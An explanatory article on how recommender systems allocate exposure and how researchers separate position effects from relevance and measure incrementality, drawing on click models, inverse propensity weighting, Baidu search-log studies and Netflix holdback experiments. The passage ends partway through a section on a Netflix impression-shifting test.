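# Exposure and Utility in Recommender Systems: When Being Shown Becomes Value

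## What do exposure and utility mean in a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few things from a large collection to show a particular person. Streaming services use recommender systems to fill a home page with films, shops use them to suggest products, and job sites use them to list candidates for an employer. The things in the collection are *items*, the people who see them are *users*, the people or firms that make or sell them are *providers*, and the company that runs the system is the *platform*.

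*Exposure* is the attention an item can expect from where the system places it. *Utility* is what somebody gains, such as a user finding a film worth watching or a provider making a sale. The system controls exposure directly, because it decides which items appear and in what order, but it affects utility only through exposure. For example, a music service can put a song at the top of its users' home pages, but it cannot make them like the song.

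In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) name two features that make recommenders hard to judge: several parties have a stake in each list, and the system chooses repeatedly. Both matter in determining who gains from a recommendation and when.

### One album, from catalogue to listener

Before anyone can gain from the recommendation of a new album, a music streaming service has to select it. Large platforms select in stages, because scoring every item carefully would take too long. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) describes the usual proportions in a shopping recommender at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A retrieval stage picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue on the order of a billion items, a second stage cuts them to hundreds, and a third puts those in their final order, all within a few hundred milliseconds. An item dropped at the first stage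 gets no exposure from that request, however well the last stage would have scored it.

The final order determines the album's placement, and platforms often set that order by predicted response. The social network X published code for its feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system predicts how likely the user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight (negative for reactions that signal dislike) and adds up the results. A high place gives the singer a better chance of an audience, but the listener gets nothing from it until the page loads.

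The next step is display, and one display of one item to one user is an *impression*. Advertisers often pay by the impression. IAB Europe's *Guide to Attention in Digital Marketing* gives their minimum standard, which is that an advertisement is "viewable" if half its pixels were on the visible part of the page for one continuous second. The platform can therefore earn money at this step, before anyone has noticed the item.

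Researchers distinguish showing an item from the user looking at it, which they call examination. De Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues (2025), in *Riding the Carousel*, analysed eye-tracking recordings of 87 people choosing films from rows of posters, a layout modelled on Netflix's home page. They counted a look when the gaze rested on one small area, and found that people tended to start at the top left. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that people looked at the top-left poster on 90.8% of screens, but at the heading just above it, which was displayed for just as long, on 25.8%. Looking takes the user a little time and gives the provider at most some recognition.

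If the album appeals, the user clicks. *Relevance* is the chance that a user who looks at an item wants it, and it is usually small. In the eye-tracking data, 2,157 looks at the top-left poster led to 101 clicks, or just under 5%. (Each person had to pick one film from the 150 on each screen, so most looks had to end without a click.)

Clicking leads to consumption, which here means listening. Clicks, listening time, likes and purchases are all forms of *engagement*, the responses that a platform can record. The names of these records can be misleading. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short, its short video format, each time the video starts to play. Shorts in the feed play automatically, so the public count now measures little more than display. YouTube kept the older measure as "engaged views". Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form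 & Live* reported that the company had set 24 August 2026 as the date for applying the new count to long videos and live streams. Creators' earnings still depend on engaged views and engaged watch hours.

Value comes last, and it differs by party. *User utility* is what the listener gets out of the album. *Provider utility* is what the singer gets, such as royalties, a follower or a sold ticket. The platform hopes to keep a subscriber. A single play can benefit some parties and not others. If a listener plays the whole album and dislikes it, they have wasted forty minutes, but the singer has earned a royalty and the platform has logged forty minutes of engagement.

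Engagement data are thus rather mixed evidence of value. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Chen (2026), at Netflix, warns that views and clicks combine the quality of a title with the model's behaviour, the way the page presents the title and the size of the audience it reaches. The *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) from IAB, the advertising industry's trade group, and MRC, its measurement auditor, similarly treat delivery, attention and outcomes such as sales as separate things to measure, and advise against using attention alone to measure outcomes.

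### The position-based model

To calculate with these steps, researchers need a number for the attention that each place on a list receives. Most of them use the *position-based model*. Each rank *k* has an *examination probability* e(k), the chance that a user looks there. A click requires a look and a wish for the item, so

P(click) = e(k) × relevance.

The two factors are independent. An item's position alone determines how likely the user is to examine it, and whether the user wants it depends only on the user and the item. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) compares this to a visitor who draws a random number at each position to decide whether to examine the item there.

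A platform can estimate e(k) from its own data, but many studies simply set it to 1/log₂(k+1). That formula comes from discounted cumulative gain, an established score for the quality of search results. It gives 1 for the first rank, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.43 for the fourth. Suppose a listener sees three albums, with relevance 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10:

| Rank | e(k) | Relevance | P(click) |
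|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to 0.476. This total, the sum of e(k) × relevance over the list, is the model's measure of user utility and also the expected number of clicks. In the reverse order, the same three albums would give 0.376. Sorting by relevance always gives the highest total, because swapping two items that are in the wrong order raises the sum by the difference in their relevance times the difference in their examination probabilities. This sorting rule is the *Probability Ranking Principle*, which was the standard way to order search results for decades.

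The formula also shows why click counts are hard to interpret. An album in third place that 30% of listeners would want gets as many clicks as an album in first place that 15% would want.

Both the logarithm and the independence of the two factors are simplifications. In the eye-tracking data from Kang and colleagues, the five posters visible in the top row drew looks on 91, 79, 80, 82 and 84% of screens. Under the logarithm, the fifth place would draw 39% as many looks as the first, but it drew 92% as many. Place also affected whether people clicked after looking. People who looked at the second poster in the top row clicked on it 3.9% of the time, against 1.3% for the second poster in the sixth row, even though the researchers had put the rows in random order. So the model can fail on a page of this kind, and the accuracy of an exposure figure depends on the e(k) used to calculate it.

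User utility in this sense is narrower than utility in the everyday sense. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) uses expected clicks as its objective but acknowledges that more clicks may not mean a more satisfied user.

An item's exposure is the sum of e(k) over all users, where k is its position in each user's ranking. An album ranked first for one user, third for another and not shown to anyone else has an exposure of 1.5. *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) also weights each user by how often they visit, because a position on a daily visitor's page gets more attention than the same position on a rare visitor's.

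An item's exposure does not account for which users see it. If the first user wants the album with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.1, the expected number of clicks is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If the two users swap places, the exposure is still 1.5 but the expected clicks fall to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) call expected clicks the *impact* of the ranking on the item, and in other settings they would count bookings or revenue instead. When impact means expected clicks, its sum over all items equals the sum of user utility over all users, because both add up the same products.

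### Why systems shuffle or rotate their lists

Exposure is scarce. Under the logarithmic convention, the top six places have 3.30 units of exposure in total, no matter who fills them. *Fair ranking* (2022), a critical survey, describes research that treats exposure as a limited resource and uses it as the measure of provider utility. This shortcut is safe when a unit of exposure is worth about the same to every provider.

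A single list cannot divide the resource evenly. Two albums of equal relevance cannot both stand first, and the one in second place gets 37% less exposure than its equal. Small differences in relevance produce gaps of the same kind. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places. Their average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less, for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper's own figure of 30% matches the gap between the two groups' shares of the total exposure, about 64% and 36%.)

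The remedy is to use more than one list. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, start from the principle that items of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure, meaning the same average exposure over many displays. If *m* of *n* items are relevant, all lists with the relevant ones on top are equally good, and there are m!(n−m)! of them. With two relevant albums out of five, there are twelve. A system that draws one of the twelve at random for each request gives both relevant albums an expected exposure of 0.82 without making the recommendations worse for the listener.

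When items differ slightly in relevance, shuffling them lowers utility, though the loss can be tiny. Shuffling all six job applicants for every employer would give each applicant an exposure of 0.55 and, by the same formula, lower the employers' utility from 2.58 to 2.56, or by less than 1%. The loss grows with the differences in relevance. Shuffling a whole catalogue would equalise exposure perfectly but make relevant items hard to find, so Diaz and colleagues measure a system by the trade-off it achieves between equal exposure and relevance.

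Six applicants can be ranked in 720 different orders, and the number soon becomes unmanageable for longer lists. Singh and Joachims avoid working with every order by using a table of the probability that each item lands at each rank, with every row and column summing to 1. For six applicants the table has 36 entries, which are enough to compute each applicant's exposure and the user's utility. A standard mathematical procedure then converts the table into a set of lists and the probability of drawing each one.

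A system can also deliberately rotate which items rank highest. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) presents an algorithm that tracks the attention each item has received and its accumulated relevance. At each new request, the algorithm reorders the list to reduce the gaps between the two, within a limit on how far the list's quality may fall. If no loss of quality is allowed, only equally relevant items can change places, so an album ranked second yesterday can rank first today if it is as relevant as the one above it. The calculation does not determine what share of exposure an item deserves, which is a question of fairness.

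### Bandits

Varying what people see also brings in information, which *bandit* algorithms are designed to collect. They repeatedly choose among options and see only the result of the option they chose, like a gambler playing slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Imagine a front page that shows one album to each visitor. Each album is an *arm*, showing it once is a *pull*, and the *reward* is the response, say 1 if the visitor plays the album and 0 otherwise. Suppose visitors would play three albums with probability 12%, 9% and 3%, but the system does not know these figures. Over 900 visitors, showing only the first album would bring 108 plays on average, while showing each album to 300 visitors would bring 72. The shortfall of 36 plays is the *regret*, the total loss compared with the best policy the system could have followed. Settling on a favourite too early is also risky. An album that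 12% of visitors would play gets no plays in its first ten displays about 28% of the time, and if the system drops it then, it collects no further data that could correct the mistake. *Exploration* means pulling arms that do not currently look best, which gives up some plays now to make better choices later. When the page shows only one album at a time, an album's exposure is its number of pulls. The designer chooses what counts as the reward, such as a click, a full listen or a subscription renewed a month later.

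## Why does a shown item go unclicked, and can a system tell unseen from unwanted?

Most impressions end without a click. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, studied a sample of 2.4 million searches from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The average search showed about eight results and drew 0.69 clicks, and more than half of the searches drew none. A system that learns from such a log needs a way to interpret the missing clicks.

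Under the position-based model, a user who did not click either did not look at the item or looked and did not want it. Suppose a service shows an album with relevance 0.6 to 100 listeners in second place on a list, where the examination probability is 0.5. Fifty of them never look at it. Of the 50 who do, 30 click and 20 decline. The log records 30 clicks and 70 impressions without a click, and it does not distinguish the 50 people who missed the album from the 20 who turned it down. Thirty of the people who missed it would have clicked if they had looked, so a system that treats every missing click as a rejection misjudges 30 of the 100 listeners.

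### Stopping, trust and lists that end too soon

The position-based model does not account for users who stop reading. In the *cascade model*, a user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive item and leaves. The chance of a click at rank *k* is the relevance of the item there times the chance that the user clicked none of the items above it. With A on top, 40% of users click A and leave, so B gets clicks from 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of users. With B on top, 60% click B and leave, so A gets clicks from 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The examination probability of the second position therefore depends on the item above it, and is 60% below A and 40% below B.

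The pure cascade model allows only one click per list. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025), a software library for click models, includes several variants for users who click more than once. In the dependent click model, the probability that a user keeps reading after a click depends on the rank. The dynamic Bayesian network separates attraction to an item, which leads to a click, from satisfaction after the click, which ends the search.

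If people did read this way, each click would also show that the user had passed over everything above the clicked item and had seen nothing below it. Eye-tracking data from Kang and colleagues support only the first part. Before clicking on a film, people had looked at nearly all the visible posters in the rows above it, as the cascade predicts. But they had also looked at nearly all the visible posters to its right, and often at rows further down, so a system that assumed those posters went unseen would have been wrong.

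Some users click on a top result because they trust the system to have put the best item there, which researchers call *trust bias*. Kang and colleagues liken this to the difference in clicks per look between the first and sixth rows of film posters. That difference was statistically significant in two of the five columns they tested.

Trust causes problems for any method that describes each place by a single number. Suppose one in five users who look at the top album and do not want it click it anyway. A's click rate in first place rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and B's from 0.60 to 0.68, while in second place they stay at 0.20 and 0.30. Second place then gets 38% as many clicks as first place for A and 44% for B, so no value of e(2) fits both albums. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) criticises most existing methods for combining position, trust and other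 effects into one number. The usual fix is an "affine" correction, which *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) lists among the established ones. It gives each place a multiplier and an added constant, which accounts for clicks that users make regardless of relevance.

Finally, the list may end before the item appears. If a page has ten places and the system ranks an album eleventh, nobody can click on the album, however relevant it is. Long pages cause a milder version of this problem, because a log can count an item as shown even if the user never scrolled to it. On the film pages that de Leon-Martinez and colleagues analysed, only three of the ten rows were visible at first.

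### Hotels in random order

Randomising the order of a list separates the effect of an item's position from the effect of its quality. Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 hotel searches made on the travel site Expedia from November 2012 to June 2013 in *The Power of Rankings*, a dissertation that became a 2018 article in *Marketing Science*. Expedia listed the hotels in random order in 31% of these searches and used its own ranking in the rest.

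Hotels nearer the top got more clicks under the random order, although they were no better on average. After adjusting for price, stars, reviews and destination, Ursu found that users clicked on hotels in the first five places 6.2 percentage points more often than on hotels in twenty-first place or lower. The gap was 2.7 points for places six to ten and 0.8 points for places sixteen to twenty.

Once users had clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it. The estimated difference in booking rate between clicks on the top five places and clicks far below was 0.01 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.28. About 6.7% of clicks in the random-order data ended in a booking. Position therefore affected bookings by changing which hotels people clicked on.

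Under Expedia's own ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top had more clicks and also more bookings per click. Expedia had put the hotels that suited each customer near the top, so position and quality were correlated, and an analyst with only the ordinary log would have attributed both differences to position. The same problem probably affected earlier studies. Ursu estimated that one position on the list was worth $2.64 on average, while estimates without a randomised ranking had gone as high as $35.

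Ursu also tested why lower places got fewer clicks. Expedia usually reserved the fifth, eleventh, seventeenth and twenty-third places for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an advertisement appeared, it pushed a hotel down one place without changing its rank among the hotels. Users clicked on the displaced hotel less often. Ursu concluded that lower places take more effort to reach, and that this reduces clicks even if users don't believe higher hotels are better. This conclusion assumes that users judge a hotel's quality by its rank among the hotels, without counting the advertisement.

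Expedia released only searches with at least one click and deliberately included extra searches that ended in a booking, so the data omit people who clicked on nothing, and the 6.7% is not the site's true booking rate. The data also don't record where users looked. The experiment separates clicking from buying, but a hotel low on the list may have lost clicks because users overlooked it or because they saw it and did not open it.

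### Learning how much attention each place gets

To correct for position, a platform needs e(k), the probability that a user examines the item in position k. Click rates depend only on the product of e(k) and relevance, so doubling every relevance and halving every examination probability would leave them unchanged. Researchers therefore set e(1) to 1 and measure the other positions relative to it.

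The two albums show how a platform can do this. Their click rates in the two possible orders are:

| Order shown | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If the service always shows A first, A gets more clicks and looks like the better album, although B is. Once the service has also shown the reverse order, it can compare A's click rates in the two places, which are 0.40 in first and 0.20 in second. The album has not changed, so the second place must get half as much attention, and e(2) = 0.5. B's click rates give the same ratio, 0.30 / 0.60.

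A full random shuffle works without tracking any single item. If the service shows each order half the time, the first place averages 0.50 clicks and the second 0.25, and the ratio is again 0.5, because both places held the same mix of albums. But shuffling a long list puts poor items at the top. According to *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018), randomised experiments were the most effective way to estimate these probabilities, but they made search worse for users.

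Swapping only neighbours disrupts the ranking less, since adjacent items usually differ little in relevance. The platform exchanges the items at ranks 1 and 2 for a small share of users, those at ranks 2 and 3 for another share, and so on, then multiplies the ratios together. Errors compound, so if every ratio were 5% too low, the estimate for rank 10 would be 37% too low. Swapping every rank with one fixed "landmark" rank avoids this compounding but moves items further from where they belong. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) uses landmark swaps in its simulations.

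A platform may already have the swaps it needs, because companies often test several ranking algorithms at once on different users, and these algorithms rank the same item differently. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) shows how to use these differences. To compare ranks 1 and 4, for example, the method collects every item that one algorithm put first and another put fourth for the same query. It divides each item's clicks at each rank by the number of times the item appeared there, so that extra showings don't inflate a rank's total, and then compares the totals. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) extends the idea, called *intervention harvesting*, to all pairs of ranks at once.

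Harvesting works only if the reason an item moved is unrelated to how much the user wanted it. An A/B test that assigns users to algorithms at random meets this condition, but personalisation breaks it. Suppose listeners always notice the item in first place and notice the one in second place half the time. The service shows A first to listeners who like its genre, 60% of whom want it, and second to everyone else, 20% of whom want it. A's click rate is then 0.60 in first place and 0.10 in second, so comparing the two would make second place appear to get a sixth of the attention of first place, instead of half.

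A different approach estimates attention and relevance together, without looking for swaps. *Expectation maximisation* (EM) begins with a guess for every e(k) and every relevance. It then works out, for each missing click, how likely it is that the user looked:

P(looked, given no click) = e(k) × (1 − relevance) / (1 − e(k) × relevance).

For B in second place, the true values give 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.7, or 29%, which matches the 20 listeners out of 70 who turned the album down. The next estimate of e(k) is the average of these probabilities over all impressions at that rank, with each click counted as a probability of 1. A similar formula updates each relevance, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

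EM is slow on large logs. In the CLAX experiments, an existing EM library took between 172 minutes and 36 hours to fit various click models to ten million searches. Hager and colleagues fitted the same models in under five minutes with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, and got about the same accuracy.

### Weighting the clicks

With e(k) in hand, the correction is simple. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by the examination probability of the place where it happened. In this use, researchers call the examination probability a *propensity*. An item's estimated relevance is

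(1 / number of impressions) × sum over its clicks of 1 / e(k).

When the service shows A above B to 100 listeners, A gets 40 clicks and B gets 30. Each click on A counts as 1 and each click on B counts as 2, so A scores 40/100 = 0.40 and B scores 60/100 = 0.60. The weighting correctly ranks B above A.

The method is correct on average because a click at rank *k* happens with probability e(k) × relevance, and dividing by e(k) leaves the relevance. Missing clicks count as zero, and the system does not need to identify which of them were rejections. It learns that 60% of listeners want B but still cannot tell whether a given listener missed the album or disliked it. Bandit algorithms that learn from ranked lists can weight their feedback in the same way. The estimate also does not show whether a user would have found the item without the recommendation.

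Weighting is noisy for items that few people look at. If an item has relevance 0.2 and sits in a place that 5% of users examine, each click counts as 20, and 100 impressions bring one click on average. About 37% of the time no one clicks and the estimate is 0. Another 37% of the time it is the correct 0.2, and in the remaining 26% it is 0.4 or more. *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* cites several studies in which this noise made the learned rankings worse when clicks were scarce. A common remedy is to cap the weights. In the Baidu study, Hager and colleagues treated any examination probability below 0.1 as 0.1. This steadies the estimates but systematically undervalues items in the least visible places. In the example above, it would halve the average estimate to 0.1.

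Weighting clicks doesn't work for an item that never appears, because its examination probability is zero and it has no clicks to weight. The platform has to give it some chance of appearing. Suppose the platform replaces the album in second place with a third album, C, in one request out of ten. Second place has an examination probability of 0.5, so C's examination probability, averaged over all requests, is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Weighting each click on C by 1/0.05 = 20 then gives an estimate over all requests that is right on average, though noisy.

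### One log, many explanations

The service needs the swap between A and B to separate examination from relevance. Suppose it had only ever shown A above B and observed click rates of 0.40 and 0.30. With e(1) fixed at 1, it can conclude that A's relevance is 0.4, but for B it knows only that e(2) × relevance = 0.30. The true values, e(2) = 0.5 and a relevance of 0.6, fit this equation. An e(2) of 0.75 and a relevance of 0.4 also fit, and would make the two albums equally good. If e(2) were 0.9, B's relevance would be 0.33 and A would be the better album. B's relevance could be anything from 0.3 to 1, and no number of further impressions in the same order would narrow the range.

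The parameters of such a model are not *identifiable*, and a more sophisticated fitting method does not solve the problem. If EM starts with e(2) at 0.75 and B's relevance at 0.4, it stays there, because those values already explain the data exactly. If it starts with both at 0.5, both settle at about 0.55. The estimates depend on the starting guess, and the output does not show this.

In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) observe that the leading methods all return single values with no sign of how far to trust them. Their model instead returns a probability distribution for every examination probability and every relevance. In tests on simulated clicks, where the true values were known, the distributions for the examination probabilities centred on those values, whereas a conventional model with single estimates underestimated these probabilities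 for the first three ranks. The new model also predicted clicks better. The widths of its distributions are a rough guide to uncertainty, since the training objective alone would eventually shrink each distribution to a single point.

### Two-tower networks and the logging policy

Many large platforms use a *two-tower model* instead of keeping a separate relevance number for every item. The model has two neural networks, called towers. The relevance tower takes in features of the item and the user or query. The bias tower takes in the item's position and sometimes other circumstances, such as device type or the item's height on the screen. The model adds the two outputs and converts the sum into a click probability. After training, the platform ranks items with the relevance tower alone. Researchers have described such systems at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex.

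Other researchers had noticed that two-tower models performed worse when they learned from clicks collected by a better ranking system. The system that collects the clicks is called the *logging policy*. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) examined whether the cause was a lack of identifiability or some other influence of the logging policy.

They first worked out when the model's parameters can be recovered, building on a proof by Mouxiang Chen and colleagues. The test uses a graph with a point for each place on the list and a line between two points if at least one item has appeared in both places for the same query. If the lines connect all the points, the parameters can be recovered, apart from one constant that fixing e(1) removes. Not every item has to move, and swaps between neighbouring places are enough to connect a whole list. But if items move only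 within places 1 to 5 and within places 6 to 10, the log cannot be used to compare attention between the two halves. If a system always gives the same ranking for a query, the graph has no lines.

Item features can also help separate the effect of position from relevance. An album that only ever appears second can be compared with a similar album that appears first, provided that the relevance tower gives similar albums similar scores. The closer the two albums are in their features, the less the model can confuse the effect of position with that of relevance. This is hard to achieve in practice because each added feature makes close matches rarer, and large networks can give very different scores to nearly identical items. Extra inputs to the bias tower make it harder still. With five positions, three content types and two kinds of device, there are 30 combinations to connect through such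 comparisons.

The logging policy also affects the estimates when the model has the wrong form. Training minimises the model's total prediction error, and items that the policy shows often in a given place weigh more in that total. A model with the wrong form always makes some errors, and these weights determine how it trades them off. If the model can reproduce users' behaviour exactly, every error can go to zero at once, so the weights do not matter. Hager and colleagues proved that the logging policy then has no effect on the estimates, as long as the parameters are identifiable.

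The two-tower model adds its scores as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click, so moving from first to second place should lower every album's log-odds by the same amount. Under the position-based model, the drop differs between albums A and B. A's click rate falls from 0.40 to 0.20, which lowers its log-odds by 0.98, while B's falls from 0.60 to 0.30, which lowers its log-odds by 1.25. A two-tower model can fit only one drop, which lies between these two values and moves towards the value for whichever album the system swaps more often.

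To test the theory, Hager and colleagues simulated a million searches using query and document features from Bing. A strong ranker ordered the results, and the researchers varied the share of searches in which a random list replaced the ranker's own. When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the position effects whatever the share, except that the version with a separate number for each document needed at least some random lists. The researchers then made the model wrong on purpose, for instance by hiding 36 of the 136 features that the ranker had used. This caused errors in the position estimates, which grew as the rankings became less random. A little error remained even when every list was random.

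They also tried weighting each impression by the inverse of the probability that the system would show that document at that rank. The weighting described earlier instead uses the probability that a user looks at the rank. As long as the rankings had some randomness, the new weighting made the estimates the same whatever the share of random lists, but the error due to the wrong model remained. Without any randomness, it could not help. These results support showing some randomised lists where possible, and checking whether the model's click predictions are wrong more often in some places than in others. The simulated users followed a known rule, but real users may not follow any of the rules that these models allow.

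### The test on Baidu's search logs

Until 2022, researchers tested most of these corrections on simulated clicks. Baidu then released a log of 1.2 billion real searches and 397,572 query-document pairs that experts had rated for relevance from 0 to 4. Researchers could now train a model on users' behavior and judge its rankings against the experts' ratings.

The team that released the data tried four standard corrections and found that none clearly beat a model that used clicks without correction. Hager and colleagues (2024) found reasons to distrust this result. A random ordering of the test documents scored higher than every model in the original comparison. The original experiments used preset examination probabilities instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. Over 20% of the documents were entries such as a box listing other people's searches, or documents with no title. The researchers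 removed these and reran the comparison.

Three versions of intervention harvesting and a form of EM all estimated that users were much more likely to examine the top positions, so the corrections probably had some position bias to correct. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Baidu did not randomise its rankings. Documents probably moved between positions because the search engine was responding to context, which could distort all four estimates in the same direction.

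The corrections did help to predict clicks. Every method that predicted clicks result by result did so more accurately with a correction than without one. Ranking was another matter. Among small models that reordered results using ready-made features, the corrections brought slight gains at best, and some made the ranking worse. The researchers also trained larger language models from scratch, with these results:

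| How the model learned from clicks | Correction for position | Ranking score against expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | none | 7.25 |
| One result at a time | two-tower | 7.46 |
| One result at a time | inverse propensity weighting | 6.30 |
| All results of a search together | none | 8.48 |
| All results of a search together | inverse propensity weighting | 7.45 |
| All results of a search together | dual learning | 7.80 |

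Hager and colleagues trained ranking models on clicks, some of them with corrections for whether users had examined a result. One such correction, dual learning, estimates relevance and examination at the same time and uses each to weight the clicks for the other. The best of these models used no correction, and one corrected model scored worse than a random order, which gets about 6.69 on discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Learning from all the results of a search together raised the uncorrected model's score by 1.23, while the best gain from any correction was 0.21. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, ranked the test documents better than every model trained on clicks.

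They considered several explanations and could not settle on one. The test data differ from the training data. Users' clicks covered only the first ten results, while experts also rated documents from much further down, and only 13% of the test queries appear in the training sample. Experts may also value different documents than searchers do, which would explain why better click prediction did not bring better rankings. In that case the test would understate what the corrections do for users. Or users may not behave as the position-based model assumes. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) warns that corrections may disappoint when real users break their assumptions. A tall box or a video can draw the eye anywhere on the page, but most corrections ignore the height and type of each result, even though Baidu's log records them.

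Later studies are difficult to compare because they use different parts of the log. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) excludes searches with no click among the first ten results, leaving 485,342. Hager and colleagues kept such searches in the 2024 study because a model needs them to learn how often people click at all.

The CLAX experiments of 2025 covered the full log of more than a billion searches, and training took under two hours on a single graphics processor. Hager and colleagues compared rankings on the smaller cleaned sample, where again the models that predicted clicks best did not reliably rank best. Cascade models ranked well, about on par with the earlier models that learned from all the results of a search together, and the better ones outperformed the two-tower model. A mixture that let different searches follow different models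 also outperformed each model in it. On Baidu's log, modeling more fully how people read and stop improved the ranking more than correcting for position alone.

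## How much of what people choose did the recommendation cause?

Correcting clicks for position shows how many users want an item, but some of those users would have found it anyway. A fan who checks a singer's page every week will play the new album whether or not the service puts it on the home page. *Incrementality* is the difference that showing an item makes:

incrementality = P(outcome if shown) − P(outcome if not shown).

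The outcome can be a click, a play, a purchase or anything else the platform records. Researchers also call this difference *uplift* or the *treatment effect*, with the recommendation as the treatment.

Suppose a video service has one free place on its home page and two films that could fill it:

| Film | Users who watch it if shown | Users who watch it if not shown | Incrementality |
|---|---|---|---|
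| X | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Y | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

Ranking by engagement picks film X, because 30% of users watch X when it is shown and only 10% watch Y when it is shown. Ranking by incrementality picks Y, because showing Y adds more views. If the service shows X to 1,000 users, 300 watch X and 10 find Y by themselves, for a total of 310 views. If it shows Y, 100 watch Y and 280 find X by themselves, for a total of 380. (This assumes that watching one film does not stop anyone from watching the other.) A log of views from the recommendation slot would record 300 for X and 100 for Y, so X would look three times as good even though showing it leads to fewer total views.

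The survey *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives a similar example from shopping. Without any recommendation, a customer has a 90% chance of buying bottled water and a 20% chance of buying an energy drink. Most traditional recommenders would suggest the water, although a recommendation can raise the chance of buying it by at most 10 percentage points and could raise the chance of buying the energy drink by up to 80. In *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020), Sato, Takemori and colleagues trace this to an assumption behind most recommenders that a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase in proportion to what it already was. That assumption fails for films X and Y.

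For one user and one film, the effect of a recommendation is 1 if the user watches only when the service shows the film, 0 if showing it changes nothing, and −1 if the recommendation puts off a user who would otherwise have watched. Nobody can observe this effect, because at any moment the service either shows the film or does not. Researchers can measure only averages over groups, and only if the groups would have behaved alike without the recommendation. An average increase of 2 percentage points could mean that the recommendation persuaded 2 users in 100, or that it persuaded 5 and put off 3.

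Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't show how many would have happened without them. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but who may well have searched for a hat anyway. To estimate how many clicks the recommendations caused, they looked for products whose pages suddenly got many more direct visits while direct visits to the recommended product stayed flat. If 1,000 extra visits to the first page bring 30 extra clicks on the recommendation, the recommendation causes clicks on 3% of visits. They found more than 4,000 such products in nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people, and estimated that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. The figure applies to products with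 sudden surges in traffic on one site in 2013 and 2014, and may not hold for others.

### Holding recommendations back

The most direct estimate comes from a *holdback group*. The platform withholds the recommendation from a random set of users, then subtracts their average outcome from that of the other users over the same period. Because the assignment is random, users in both groups want the item equally on average. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which a Latin American shopping site randomly split 600,000 users between a version with recommendations and one without. After a month, recommendations had raised page views per user by 5 to 9%.

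Detecting small effects requires very large groups. A test needs about 8,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting film X's 2-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. For a 0.1-point effect, it needs about 3.2 million in each group.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report a 60-day test on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other group got every improvement that Netflix released during the test. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and days with at least one play by 0.21%.

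The test also shows that choices follow exposure only loosely. The new recommender moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations but by only 1.2% for plays. Viewers can search for a hit that the home page no longer shows them, or continue a series they have already started.

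These figures measure the effect of two months of improvements, not the total viewing that Netflix's recommendations cause. According to Aridor and colleagues, about 80% of viewing hours come through recommendations, but that figure counts where plays start, as the Amazon figure counts clicks. A holdback group with no recommendations would answer the question, but Netflix's home page consists mostly of recommendations, so those subscribers would get a much worse service.

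### Shifting impressions at Netflix

A platform can instead show some items a little more and others a little less. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside that category. The changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests of its recommender.

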